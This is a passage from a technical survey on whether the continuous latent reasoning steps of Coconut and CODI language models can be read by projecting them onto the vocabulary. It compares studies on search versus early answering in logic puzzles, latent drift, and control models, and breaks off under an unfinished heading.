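Vocabulary projection suits school arithmetic because most small numbers are single tokens. The categories in ProsQA and PrOntoQA have invented names such as "terpus", which the tokeniser splits into pieces, so a list of top tokens at a latent position can show only a fragment of a name. Researchers have to score whole names another way, and the method they choose affects their findings. Some conclude that Coconut searches many paths at once, while others conclude that it has its answer before the first latent.

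### Scoring a name made of several tokens

Hao and colleagues let the model produce a few latents, switch it back to text, and measure how likely it is to write each category name next. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* gives the calculation as a product over the tokens of the name:

p(name) = p(token₁ | context, "Every") × p(token₂ | context, "Every", token₁) × …

The context is the question and the latents so far, followed by "Every", because most steps in a ProsQA trace begin with that word, as in "Every terpus is a brimpus". Suppose the tokeniser splits "terpus" into "ter" and "pus". If the model gives "ter" a probability of 0.6 after "Every", and then gives "pus" 0.95, the name scores 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The candidates' scores needn't add up to one, because the model could also write something else.

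This method takes its probabilities from the model's final vectors at "Every" and at the tokens after it, where the model can attend to the question as well as the latents. The result will therefore look the same whether the latents already contained the next category or the model worked it out only at those tokens.

### Three ways to solve one puzzle

The full version of the puzzle about Tom has 23 facts, and ten of them concern categories that Tom belongs to:

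- Tom is a terpus and a dumpus.
- Every terpus is a fompus, a gerpus, a brimpus and a lorpus.
- Every gerpus is a brimpus and a lorpus.
- Every fompus is a yerpus.
- Every brimpus is a lempus.

The question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Only the facts about two other characters, Alex and Davis, lead to scrompus. The table shows which names should stand out after each latent if the model searches breadth-first (exploring every branch one step at a time), follows the correct path, or already has the answer.

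| Latents used | Breadth-first search | Following one path | Answer already chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | terpus | lempus |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | brimpus | lempus |
| 3 | yerpus, lempus | lempus | lempus |

By the third latent, lempus is in every column, so only the earlier latents can tell the three apart.

### The evidence for breadth-first search

Hao and colleagues support the breadth-first interpretation with a puzzle in which Alex belongs directly to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one latent, lempus scored highest, at 0.33. After two, rorpus, which Alex reaches through grimpus, scored highest, at 0.87. A model that followed only the top-scoring category from the first step would have continued from lempus instead.

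Hao and colleagues found a similar narrowing across the test set. After one latent, the second and third candidates usually had a sizeable share of the probability. After two, more of the probability was on the leading candidate. The scores also separated correct from incorrect categories more clearly when few steps remained in the chain. They suggest that latent reasoning helps with planning because it lets the model put off the early choices, which are the hardest to judge.

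However, the spread of probability may only reflect uncertainty about the next token, as with the 180 and the 9 in the arithmetic example.

### A latent as a sum of reachable nodes

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how a latent could carry out such a search. They proved that a transformer with only two layers can decide which of two nodes is reachable in a directed graph if its latents take the form

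t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over every node v in V_c.

Here t_c is the c-th latent (position c − 1), V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, |V_c| is its size, and u_v is the embedding of node v. The proof assumes that the node embeddings have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so the inner product of t_c and u_v is 1/√|V_c| if v is in V_c and 0 if it isn't.

For Tom, the first latent would combine three nodes (Tom, terpus and dumpus), each with an inner product of 0.58 with it. The second would combine seven nodes, at 0.38 each, and the third nine, at 0.33 each. The nine include lempus but not scrompus, so the model can answer by comparing 0.33 for lempus with 0 for scrompus.

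The two layers produce each new latent as follows:

1. In the first layer, the marker at the end of each fact copies in the two nodes that the fact connects.
2. In the second layer, the current latent attends to every fact whose starting node it contains, and adds that fact's end node. A latent containing terpus picks up fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus in one step.
3. An MLP removes nodes with very little weight and makes the remaining weights equal, and normalisation restores the length.

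The number of latents needed grows with the longest distance between two nodes in the graph. When a transformer of fixed depth uses written reasoning instead, the number of steps in the best known method grows with the square of the number of nodes. Nobody has shown that written reasoning can't do better, so the proof doesn't establish that latents are necessary.

#### What a trained model does

Training may not find suitable weights even if a proof shows they exist, so Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps. They gave every node its own token, which avoids the problem of split names. The model solved nearly all the puzzles with latents, while two-layer models that reasoned in writing or answered directly solved about 75%. A 12-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%.

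Each latent was read by taking its inner product with every node embedding, which gives each node a score. This resembles nearest-token decoding restricted to the nodes, except that it doesn't correct for vector length. Nodes within reach scored higher than the others, as the theory predicts, but they weren't weighted equally. For the i-th latent, nodes exactly i steps away scored higher than nearer ones, and those on the correct path scored highest.

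The model's attention narrowed in the same way. At the first step, facts on the correct path received an average score of 2.54, not far above the 2.12 for all reachable facts. By the fourth step, the average was 2.23 for facts on the correct path and 0.29 for all reachable facts.

The training method probably encourages some of this pattern. At stage *i*, the model is trained to output the *i*-th node on the path after *i* latents. When it can't yet identify the correct branch, spreading probability over all the nodes at that distance from the start keeps its loss low. Zhu and colleagues also trained a variant in which a random node at the same distance replaced the correct node in the intermediate stages. The model still solved nearly all the puzzles and still favoured the correct path, a result they don't explain.

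*Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, analyses why training a simplified two-layer model produces latents that combine several nodes. It tracks the attention score that matches a latent to the facts leading out of its nodes, which measures the strength of the model's local search. Under mild assumptions, this score stays bounded during training, so the model uses what it finds in the graph without committing fully to one branch.

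### Fine-tuned models barely need their latents

The breadth-first reading assumes that Coconut needs its latents to solve the puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this on the fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama models by inserting the end-of-thought marker early, so that the model had to answer at once. They recorded how much of its reasoning each model needed before it settled on the answer it gives after all six latents, whether or not that answer is correct. For explicit reasoning, they removed whole written steps.

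| Base model | Dataset | Explicit reasoning (%) | Coconut (%) | CODI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | GSM8k-Aug | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| | PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latents as with six. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found the same with a separately trained GPT-2 Coconut model, whose accuracy on ProsQA fell from 98.0% to 97.8% without latents.

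To test whether the models use problem-specific information in the latents, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept all six latents but replaced each with the average for its position over the validation set. Accuracy on ProsQA and PrOntoQA changed by between −0.1 and +0.2 percentage points, while accuracy on arithmetic fell by 5.8 points for Coconut on Llama and by 25.0 to 31.5 points for the other three models. On the logic puzzles, the models therefore seem not to need problem-specific information from the latents.

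For this reason, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for reasoning traces only in arithmetic, and their success rates have no counterpart for logic puzzles.

Hao and colleagues found that accuracy on ProsQA rose as Coconut used more latents, which seems to contradict the early-stopping result. But their model wrote out the remaining steps before answering, so it wrote more steps when it used fewer latents. These written chains often included invented facts or ended at the wrong category. Dilgren and Wiegreffe believe that a model made to answer immediately would have done just as well without latents.

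### Where Coconut's advantage comes from

If the latents contribute so little, something else must explain why Coconut beats direct answering on ProsQA. To investigate, Dilgren and Wiegreffe extended their three-mode training to the logic puzzles, so that direct answers, written reasoning and latents again shared the same weights and training data. The table shows each mode's accuracy on ProsQA.

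| Base model | Latent method | Direct answer (%) | Latents (%) | Written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Coconut | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| | CODI | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| | CODI | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

A GPT-2 model trained only to answer directly scores 76.0%. One also trained with Coconut scores 94.2% with or without latents, so the advantage seems to come from training on the gold traces rather than from the extra computation.

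Because the modes share weights, training with latents might have improved the direct answers too, but an experiment from the original Coconut study makes this less likely to be the main cause. Hao and colleagues removed the written steps on the same schedule but put no latents in their place. The resulting model scored 95.5% on ProsQA and 99.9% on PrOntoQA, compared with 97.0% and 99.8% for Coconut.

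### The answer in the first latent

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also reinterpret the narrowing that Hao and colleagues reported. Hao and colleagues' analysis measures the leading candidate's probability but doesn't identify the candidate. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the top node in the first latent is the model's final answer. Growing concentration would then mean increasing confidence in an answer the model already has. They don't report how often this holds.

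Reading a latent directly and having the model write the next step may not measure the same thing. In the Alex example, the candidates after the first latent are the categories one step away, and the final answer is usually further away. ProsQA's answers are also always end points of the graph, with no facts leading out of them. If lempus is the answer, no step in a correct trace can begin "Every lempus is a …", so a model that has learned the format will give lempus a low score after "Every", even if its latent already contains the answer. The same model could therefore appear to be searching when it has to write the next step and to have finished when someone reads the latent directly. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* also finds Coconut's node pattern in a pause-token control, which has no fed-back vectors to search with.

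In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) projected the hidden state at each latent position onto the vocabulary and divided the probability among four groups: the correct next node, neighbouring nodes on wrong branches, the final answer, and all other nodes. In a fine-tuned GPT-2 Coconut model, the final answer dominated from the first position onwards. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next node dominated until the last step, as one would expect from a model following the path.

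They also removed the latents and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 99.0%. Across three SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the largest drop was 1.0 point.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model finds the answer while processing the question and then copies it through the latents. The 17 of 500 test puzzles that Coconut solved only with latents may be exceptions. In those puzzles, the final answer had only about 25% to 35% of the probability at the latent positions, so the model may have needed the latents to settle on it.

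### How a model could answer without searching

Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can find the right path in every PrOntoQA puzzle by always moving to the category with the most facts about it. In the puzzle about Stella, three facts begin with zumpus and two with brimpus, her other category. At each later fork, the correct category has three facts and the other has one. A model could therefore solve the puzzles by counting how often each name appears, without any logic, though Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't show that the models do this.

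ProsQA has weaker clues. Cheng and Zhang (2026) found in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* that the dataset's graph generator tends to give the correct answer fewer incoming links than the wrong one. They trained small four-layer models from scratch on an extended version of the task. When they redirected one or two irrelevant links to reverse this difference, accuracy changed strongly for models that answered directly or used pause tokens, but much less for models with latents.

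Pretrained GPT-2 and Llama models may have learned the same clue, but this experiment didn't include them. The clue is also missing from some puzzles, such as Tom's, where exactly one fact leads to each of the two candidates.

As latents replaced GPT-2 Coconut's written steps, its accuracy rose, but its answers became less likely to change to match edits to a ProsQA puzzle. This is another sign of shortcuts in the fine-tuned models.

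### Models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained two-layer models from scratch, applying Zhu and colleagues' style of training to a simplified ProsQA with 40 tokens. These models did show several candidates at once. The correct next node had the most probability at the intermediate positions, but neighbouring nodes on wrong branches kept a substantial share. Without latents, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in one run.

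The size of that drop probably overstates how much search happens in the latents. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so a model at 13.8% must often be outputting some other node or consistently choosing the wrong candidate. One likely reason is that the number of latents in training determines how far along the path the next node should be, so the model isn't trained to give the final answer without latents.

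Even so, these results explain much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues studied small models trained from scratch, which spread their latents over several nodes and fail without the latents. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied pretrained models with 12 or more layers, which can find the answer before the first latent. Both can be right about their own models. But Hao and colleagues' breadth-first interpretation loses most of its support, because their ProsQA experiments used a pretrained GPT-2.

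It is less clear which difference between the models matters. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining does. They fed equal mixtures of token embeddings into Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model with about a billion parameters, and found that its last layers concentrated the output on very few tokens. This tendency grew gradually during pretraining, and a randomly initialised model didn't have it. But training a small model to reason in writing before introducing latents didn't remove the mixed readout, so learning to predict the next token can't fully explain the difference.

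#### Beyond two layers

Depth could matter too, since a model with more layers can take more steps while reading the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained models of four depths from scratch, with three runs per depth. The table gives average accuracy, and the last column includes the standard deviation across runs.

| Layers | With latents (%) | Without latents (%) | Difference (points) |
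|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 30.9 | 65.1 ± 9.0 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 33.2 | 63.7 ± 23.7 |
| 8 | 83.4 | 67.9 | 15.4 ± 3.1 |
| 12 | 71.7 | 54.4 | 17.3 ± 26.8 |

The main text of their study concludes from single runs that deeper models still depend on their latents, but the repeated runs suggest that this dependence weakens considerably at 8 and 12 layers. Readouts from the 8- and 12-layer models also show the final answer early, with no progress through intermediate nodes, much like those from fine-tuned GPT-2. The 12-layer runs vary too much to support a firm conclusion, and the 12-layer models are also worse at the task.

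Width has a clearer effect. Two-layer models with 64-dimensional embeddings solved 64.9% of puzzles with latents and 62.3% without. With 384 dimensions, they solved 91.6% with latents and 57.8% without. Adding layers to the narrow models helped little, and even with 12 layers they solved only 68.3%. This fits the theory, because a latent can hold many nodes separately only if their embeddings are close to perpendicular, which is easier with more dimensions.

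Cheng and Zhang provide the best evidence of search beyond two layers. They trained four-layer models on puzzles with three to six steps. The versions with latents learned from answers alone, but still did better than the others on puzzles with seven to twelve steps. Cheng and Zhang compared how similar the latents were across puzzles with how similar the sets of reachable nodes were, without decoding node names. They found that later latents matched later stages of a forward search.

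They then made pairs of puzzles that differed by two swapped links, which reversed the answer, and copied a latent from one puzzle's run into the other's. In one set of eight-step puzzles with the swap at step four, copying the latent increased the share of answers that switched by up to 69.9 percentage points. Links later in the path affected later latents, as expected from a step-by-step search.

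This pattern was clear only in a model that had to answer from its latents alone. It was weaker in the version closest to Coconut, which could also look back at the question. A model may therefore be more likely to search in its latents when it can't get the answer another way. None of these studies fine-tuned a pretrained model under that restriction, so it is unclear whether GPT-2 or Llama would develop latents with readable search steps.

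## How far latents lie from the token embeddings, and what that does to the readout

Vocabulary projection works only if latents point in directions that the token vectors can pick out, and neither Coconut's training nor CODI's requires this. In the last stage of Coconut's curriculum, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | question, z₁, …, z_K, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where the a's are the tokens of the answer and the z's are the latents. No term compares the latents with a token embedding, so a latent can move anywhere as long as later positions can still use it. CODI's alignment loss doesn't prevent this either, because it applies only at the colon before the answer.

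Several studies have measured this movement, called drift, and some treat it as evidence that latents are unreadable. Whether drift supports that conclusion depends on how the latents move.

### Coconut's collapse at five latents

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, trained Coconut on GSM8k-Aug with increasing numbers of latents. Accuracy generally rose from one latent to four, then fell to 12.5% with five. The five-latent model did worse than both their standard Coconut model (36.6%) and their GPT-2 model that answers without reasoning (19.1%).

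They count one latent per written step, and each latent stands for two fed-back vectors. Their five latents are therefore ten vectors, compared with the usual six.

To see what had changed, they calculated two averages over the K latent vectors:

- mean spacing = 2/(K(K−1)) × Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, summed over every pair of latents
- mean distance to the vocabulary centre = (1/K) × Σ ‖zₖ − μ‖, where μ is the average of all the token embeddings.

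The last column of the table gives the approximate angle between two typical latents, measured from the vocabulary centre and calculated from these averages.

| Model | Mean spacing | Distance to centre | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 latent | 20.30 | 36.20 | 33° |
| 2 latents | 23.46 | 28.82 | 48° |
| 4 latents | 27.56 | 27.83 | 59° |
| 5 latents, normal | 28.34 | 28.34 | 60° |
| 5 latents, failed | 4.21 | 39.39 | 6° |
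| 5 latents, trained with SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 | 67° |

The spacing between latents separates the failed model from the others much more clearly than their distance from the centre does. The failed model's latents are bunched together and further out. Wei and colleagues interpret the greater distance as a loss of connection to the tokens the latents should represent. But the one-latent model hadn't collapsed, and its latents are almost as far out as the failed model's (36.20 against 39.39). The SIM-CoT model's latents are also slightly further out than those of the normal five-latent model.

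The failed model's latents also still decode to recognisable tokens. Wei and colleagues looked at the top eight tokens for each latent and found that they were mostly numbers and much the same from one latent to the next. In their example of a normal model, the tokens are more varied and include operators.

The small spacing explains the repetition. A token with output row u gets the scores u · zᵢ and u · zⱼ from two latents, and these can differ by at most ‖u‖ × ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖. When the typical spacing falls from 28.34 to 4.21, that limit shrinks by a factor of almost seven, so the ranked lists have much less room to differ.

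Wei and colleagues blame the collapse on a lack of supervision for individual steps. Their remedy, SIM-CoT, trains the model alongside a decoder that has to write out each reasoning step from the corresponding latent. The decoder can later be used to read the latents. SIM-CoT raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%. The improvement shows that the extra supervision helps, but not that drift caused the collapse. The latents may have become similar because training had already failed for some other reason.

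### The disagreement over operators

According to Wei and colleagues, successful reasoning needs latents that capture both numbers and operators, and the failed model lost the operators almost completely. Other readouts rarely contain operators even when the model works well. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found so few operators in their top-ten lists that they ignored them when searching for reasoning traces. In the lists for Carmen's puzzles, the word "plus" ranks only tenth at position 2.

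The length of the lists can't explain the difference, since ten tokens should reveal more operators than eight. The type of model probably can't either, because both groups studied Coconut with two vectors per written step, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models included GPT-2. Three other differences might matter:

- **What counts as an operator.** Wei and colleagues refer to "operators or symbolic information", which could include equals signs and brackets. Equation brackets are common in CODI's lists too, but they don't reveal which operation the model performed.
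- **How many latents the model has.** Wei and colleagues report that operator accuracy declines as the number of latents grows from one to five. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 model has six vectors, or three latents by Wei and colleagues' count, so some of the decline may already have happened.
- **How the evidence was collected.** The printed comparison of decoded tokens is a single example from each kind of model. Wei and colleagues also plot operator accuracy, but they don't explain how they decided whether an operator was correct.

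Wei and colleagues report that number, operator and answer accuracy all fall between one and five latents, which is puzzling because they also report that overall accuracy generally rises up to four. Counting the same list of symbols in both groups' models would show whether the two groups' results disagree.

CODI performs nearly as well as explicit reasoning on arithmetic even though few operators appear in its readout, so a lack of operators there is not a sign of failed reasoning.

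### Latents that are far away before any training

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared latents with the token embeddings of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the vectors along three of these directions.

Before the model processes them, the embeddings at the latent positions overlap with the vocabulary embeddings, but after Coconut-style reasoning the latents lie far from the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues conclude that latents are hard to interpret and serve mainly as placeholders, and that fine-tuning may affect only the text that follows the latents. They also base the placeholder claim on experiments that perturb or swap latents, but those experiments test whether the model uses a latent, not whether a person can read it.

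One of their own plots weakens the argument from distance. They ran the same reasoning procedure on a model without fine-tuning, and its latents were also far from the token embeddings. Coconut's training therefore can't be the source of the separation. It may just be the normal difference between vectors leaving the last layer and vectors entering the first.

In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared token embeddings with ordinary final-layer vectors from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8k, as a baseline without latent reasoning. The two sets formed clearly separate groups in a PCA plot and differed in mean and variance. The same was true of a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics.

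The model uses these ordinary vectors to choose its next word, so they must decode well. Llama 3.2 1B has tied embeddings, so the token embeddings that its final-layer vectors lie far from are also the rows that decode them. A vector can therefore lie far from the token embeddings and still give a good vocabulary readout.

The comparison is even less informative for Llama 3 8B, which, like Llama 3.1 8B, has separate input and output matrices. Zhang and colleagues plotted the input embeddings, but vocabulary projection would use the output matrix.

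#### Feeding a latent back is a different problem

A latent's distance from the token embeddings may still affect how well the model processes it. Deng and colleagues point out that pretraining adjusts the early layers to token embeddings, so these layers may handle final-layer vectors badly. They suggest that this is one reason Coconut's training is unstable.

Length alone can account for much of the mismatch. *Fill the GAP* (2026) reports that in a vision-language model, the final normalised vectors at text positions are about 290 times as long as the input text embeddings. Simply rescaling the latents of Monet-7B, a visual reasoning model, improved its performance.

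When a latent is much longer than the token embeddings, its Euclidean distance to them reveals almost nothing about its meaning. If every embedding had a length of 1, a latent of length 290 would be between 289 and 291 away from any token, whichever way it pointed. Vocabulary projection could still rank the tokens clearly.

### Which movements spoil the readout

A latent's distance to the vocabulary centre is a poor measure of readability because the centre is an average of tens of thousands of embeddings, not a token. A latent at the centre would have a distance of zero without resembling any particular word. In the earlier two-token example, the centre is at (2, 0.5), and the vector (6, 0) is 4.0 away from it even though it points in the same direction as token A's embedding.

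PCA plots have a different weakness. A three-dimensional plot shows only three directions in the 4,096-dimensional space of Llama 3 8B's vectors. If every latent shares a large offset from the embeddings, that offset will dominate the plot. The difference between a latent that decodes to 24 and one that decodes to 28 may be small by comparison and lie in directions the plot omits.

The table shows how four simple changes would affect Wei and colleagues' two measures and the ranking from vocabulary projection.

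| Change to the latents | Mean spacing | Distance to centre | Token ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All become longer by the same factor | Grows | Usually grows | Stays the same |
| All rotate around the vocabulary centre | Stays the same | Stays the same | Can change completely |
| All shift by the same vector | Stays the same | Can grow or shrink | Changes if the shift favours some tokens |
| All converge on one point | Shrinks to zero | Can grow or shrink | Becomes the same at every position |

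Changing a latent's length doesn't affect the ranking of tokens, because it multiplies every token's score by the same positive number. The final normalisation would remove the change anyway.

#### Rotation away from the token directions

Rotation can make a readout useless without affecting either distance measure, because the information no longer lines up with the token rows.

In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), simple classifiers trained on the hidden vectors of a language model doing addition could identify the current digit with over 80% accuracy from about layer 24. The logit lens recovered little until layer 30, then quickly caught up. The study's explanation is that the last layers rotate the result into the directions used for vocabulary output.

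Coconut and CODI take their latents from after the final layer, so in a pretrained model this rotation has already happened. Further training could undo it, but the arithmetic results suggest that it mostly doesn't, at least for small numbers. The search for reasoning traces in Coconut's latents on GPT-2 succeeded on 93% of correctly answered problems, which would be very unlikely if the latents had rotated away from the number tokens.

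#### Collapse onto the same few vectors

Latents can collapse within a problem or across problems. In Wei and colleagues' failed model, the latents within a problem became almost identical. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) compared latents across problems. In its PCA plots, Coconut's latents from different problems converge on nearly the same points after two steps. If they converged in every dimension, the later latents would decode to the same tokens whatever the question.

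The readouts from Coconut on GPT-2 don't show this collapse. At position 6, the top token is 70 for Carmen's puzzles and 122 for Rani's crabs. The collapse may affect only some trained versions of Coconut, or the plots may hide the differences that determine the top token.

CODI raises the same problem. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes CODI's latents as collapsing into two alternating representations and attributes this to the lack of direct supervision. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) also finds that CODI's latents converge into two groups, and that Coconut's are better separated.

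Two groups of latents are consistent with CODI's alternation between readable and unreadable positions on GPT-2. But the readable latents decode to different numbers for different problems, such as 28 for the problem about Walt and 15 for the one about Terry. So each group must contain enough variation to identify a number, even if its latents look almost the same in a plot.

Supervising each step doesn't fully prevent collapse either. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that 99% of its training problems have fewer than six steps, so SIM-CoT's last latents often have no step to represent and become redundant. Wei and colleagues also observe that once their model reaches the answer, the remaining latents repeat it. In that case, repetition in the readout may only mean the model has finished.

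### Keeping latents among the token embeddings

Some researchers have tried to prevent drift by restricting what the model can feed back. Deng and colleagues do this with Latent-SFT, which builds each latent from token embeddings:

z = Σᵥ αᵥ eᵥ, where α = softmax(scores / τ).

Here eᵥ is the embedding of token v, αᵥ is its weight, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. If the model gives "8" a weight of 0.6 and "6" a weight of 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "8" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "6".

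The softmax restricts such latents to mixtures of token embeddings whose weights are positive and sum to one. These mixtures can't be longer than the longest embedding, which removes the extreme difference in length. Deng and colleagues describe the latents as lying in the span of the embeddings, but that condition alone wouldn't restrict them much. Llama 3.2 1B has many more tokens than dimensions, so combinations with unrestricted weights could probably produce almost any vector.

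Training has two stages. First, an encoder compresses short stretches of written reasoning into these mixtures, and the model learns to continue the solution from them. Then the model learns to produce the mixtures itself, with random noise added to the target weights to keep it from memorising them.

On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this method solved 52.4% of GSM8k-Aug problems. When Deng and colleagues used raw hidden vectors in the same training procedure, the model solved 41.1%, and with explicit reasoning it solved 49.4%. On a 7-billion-parameter model, switching from hidden vectors to mixtures raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 67.8% to 79.8%.

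These results show that the restriction helps within Latent-SFT, but not that good latent reasoning needs it. CODI has no such restriction and reached 56.0% on GSM8k-Aug with Llama-3.2-1B in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication. Deng and colleagues list only 13.3% for CODI, so their comparison with it isn't very informative.

Applying the idea to an already trained Coconut model had little effect. Wei and colleagues added to each latent a mixture of token embeddings weighted by the latent's own vocabulary probabilities. Accuracy on GSM8k-Aug rose from 36.6% to 36.7%.

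#### Mixtures aren't always readable

A mixture of token embeddings is easier to interpret than a raw latent because its weights completely determine the new input vector. A raw latent may contain something that no token picks up.

A latent's highest-weighted token is not necessarily meaningful. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, the solver has to work out 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. The highest-weighted tokens, read in order, are `47 <<000=>>9218 <<18`. Apart from the final 18, the solution is hard to find in this string, which contains no arithmetic operators. Deng and colleagues call the tokens unintelligible to humans.

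One reason may be that the top token poorly summarizes a mixture in which many tokens have substantial weight. Using the top 100 tokens, Deng and colleagues estimate that the latents support three or four solution paths on average. But different solutions to one problem share many numbers and symbols, so a latent could score well on several paths without representing them separately.

Pretrained models may also fail to maintain a mixture. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) shows that repeatedly converting a vector to token weights and feeding the mixture back can either amplify small differences until one token dominates or shrink them until different mixtures become indistinguishable. The pretrained models in the study mostly amplified differences. This would make the top token a better description of the latent, but would lose the alternatives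 that mixtures are meant to preserve.

#### Following the path of the written reasoning

Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, use a looser restriction. In written reasoning, each new token moves the input from one embedding to another. Their method, GLR, trains a small network to predict this movement from the current hidden vector h:

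zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + g(hᵢ₋₁), with g trained to approximate eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁.

After a fixed number of latent steps, the model goes back to writing text. On MATH-500, ten latent steps reduced the median length of Qwen3-1.7B's correct solutions from 1,876 steps to 334. With a limit of 1,024 steps, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 53.6%. With the longest limits, however, ordinary written reasoning caught up and was often more accurate.

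Latents end up far from the path of token embeddings, even though GLR was meant to keep them close to it. Kumar and colleagues matched each latent to a position in a written solution and measured its cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from the token embedding there. By the last latent step, the average distance was 0.98 to 0.99, so the latents were almost perpendicular to the matched embeddings. They also found that, on each of three benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of latents had a token from the next stretch of the written solution among their ten nearest tokens.

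Nearest-token decoding therefore fails almost completely on these latents, but the model still depends on their directions. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the learned movements with movements of the same length in directions chosen by a randomly initialised network, accuracy fell by 19.3 percentage points. Drift was also nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, deliberately tie their latents less closely to the vocabulary. The latents are mixtures of about 12,000 to 25,000 learned vectors, which start as copies of common token embeddings but can change during training. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 86.2% of problems, versus 85.2% for a similar method that mixes ordinary token embeddings. Single-attempt accuracy was lower, at 57.3% versus 61.4%.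 A reader could label each learned vector with the token it started from, but the labels would become less reliable as the vectors changed.

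## The same readouts in control models, and tests of causal influence

A latent can decode to the right number for reasons largely unrelated to latent reasoning. The model may have worked out the number while reading the question and kept it. Training on written equations may have taught it to rank such numbers highly regardless of the vector it receives. The projection may also favour small numbers on any arithmetic problem, so some match by chance. Reading the same positions in models that lack part of Coconut's or CODI's method helps to separate these explanations, and changing the vectors shows whether the answer depends on them.

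### The comparison models

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* uses both approaches. It compares Coconut and CODI with four other models, all based on the same pretrained GPT-2 Small:

- The base model has had no training on the task.
- The explicit model learned to write out the equations and has never used latents.
- The pause-token control follows Coconut's curriculum and input format, but receives learned tokens instead of its own fed-back vectors.
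- Perturbed Coconut feeds its vectors back as usual, but each training step has a 30% chance of practising a stage of the curriculum other than the current one.

The base and explicit models normally have no latent positions, so the researchers added some for the readout. If feeding vectors back is what makes intermediate values readable, Coconut should show many more of them than the pause-token control. If CODI's distillation causes its readable and unreadable positions to alternate, the other models shouldn't show this pattern.

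The researchers projected the final-layer vector at each position onto the vocabulary and looked for intermediate values from the gold trace. A position's hit rate is the share of problems in which its decoded tokens include any of those values. Step alignment also requires the first position to show the first value, the second position the second, and so on. The superposition rate is the share of decoded-token lists that contain at least two different intermediate values.

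The table gives hit rates on arithmetic for the GPT-2 models, as percentages.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Explicit | 51.6 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| Pause-token | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| Coconut | 29.4 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 45.4 |
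| Perturbed Coconut | 44.4 | 44.4 | 52.6 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 30.1 | 46.6 | 42.1 |
| CODI | 75.1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 0.5 | 70.1 | 41.5 |

The base model's near-zero rate shows that the projection doesn't find correct values in just any GPT-2 vector. But it can find them without CODI's distillation or any other latent training. About half of the explicit model's lists at position 0 contain an intermediate value, even though that model was never trained with latents.

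The explicit model and Coconut also alternate, possibly because of how the equations are formatted. In the training text, closing brackets follow a result, so a model that receives a vector resembling "24" may predict brackets next. CODI's lists for Walt's walk fit this explanation, since `>>` ranks first at position 5.

Coconut's readable positions are 1, 3 and 5, the opposite of CODI's pattern. In the examples Dilgren and Wiegreffe print from another Coconut model built on GPT-2, the results appear at positions 1, 4 and 6. The position of a result may therefore depend on the training run.

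#### Why the pause-token model scores highest

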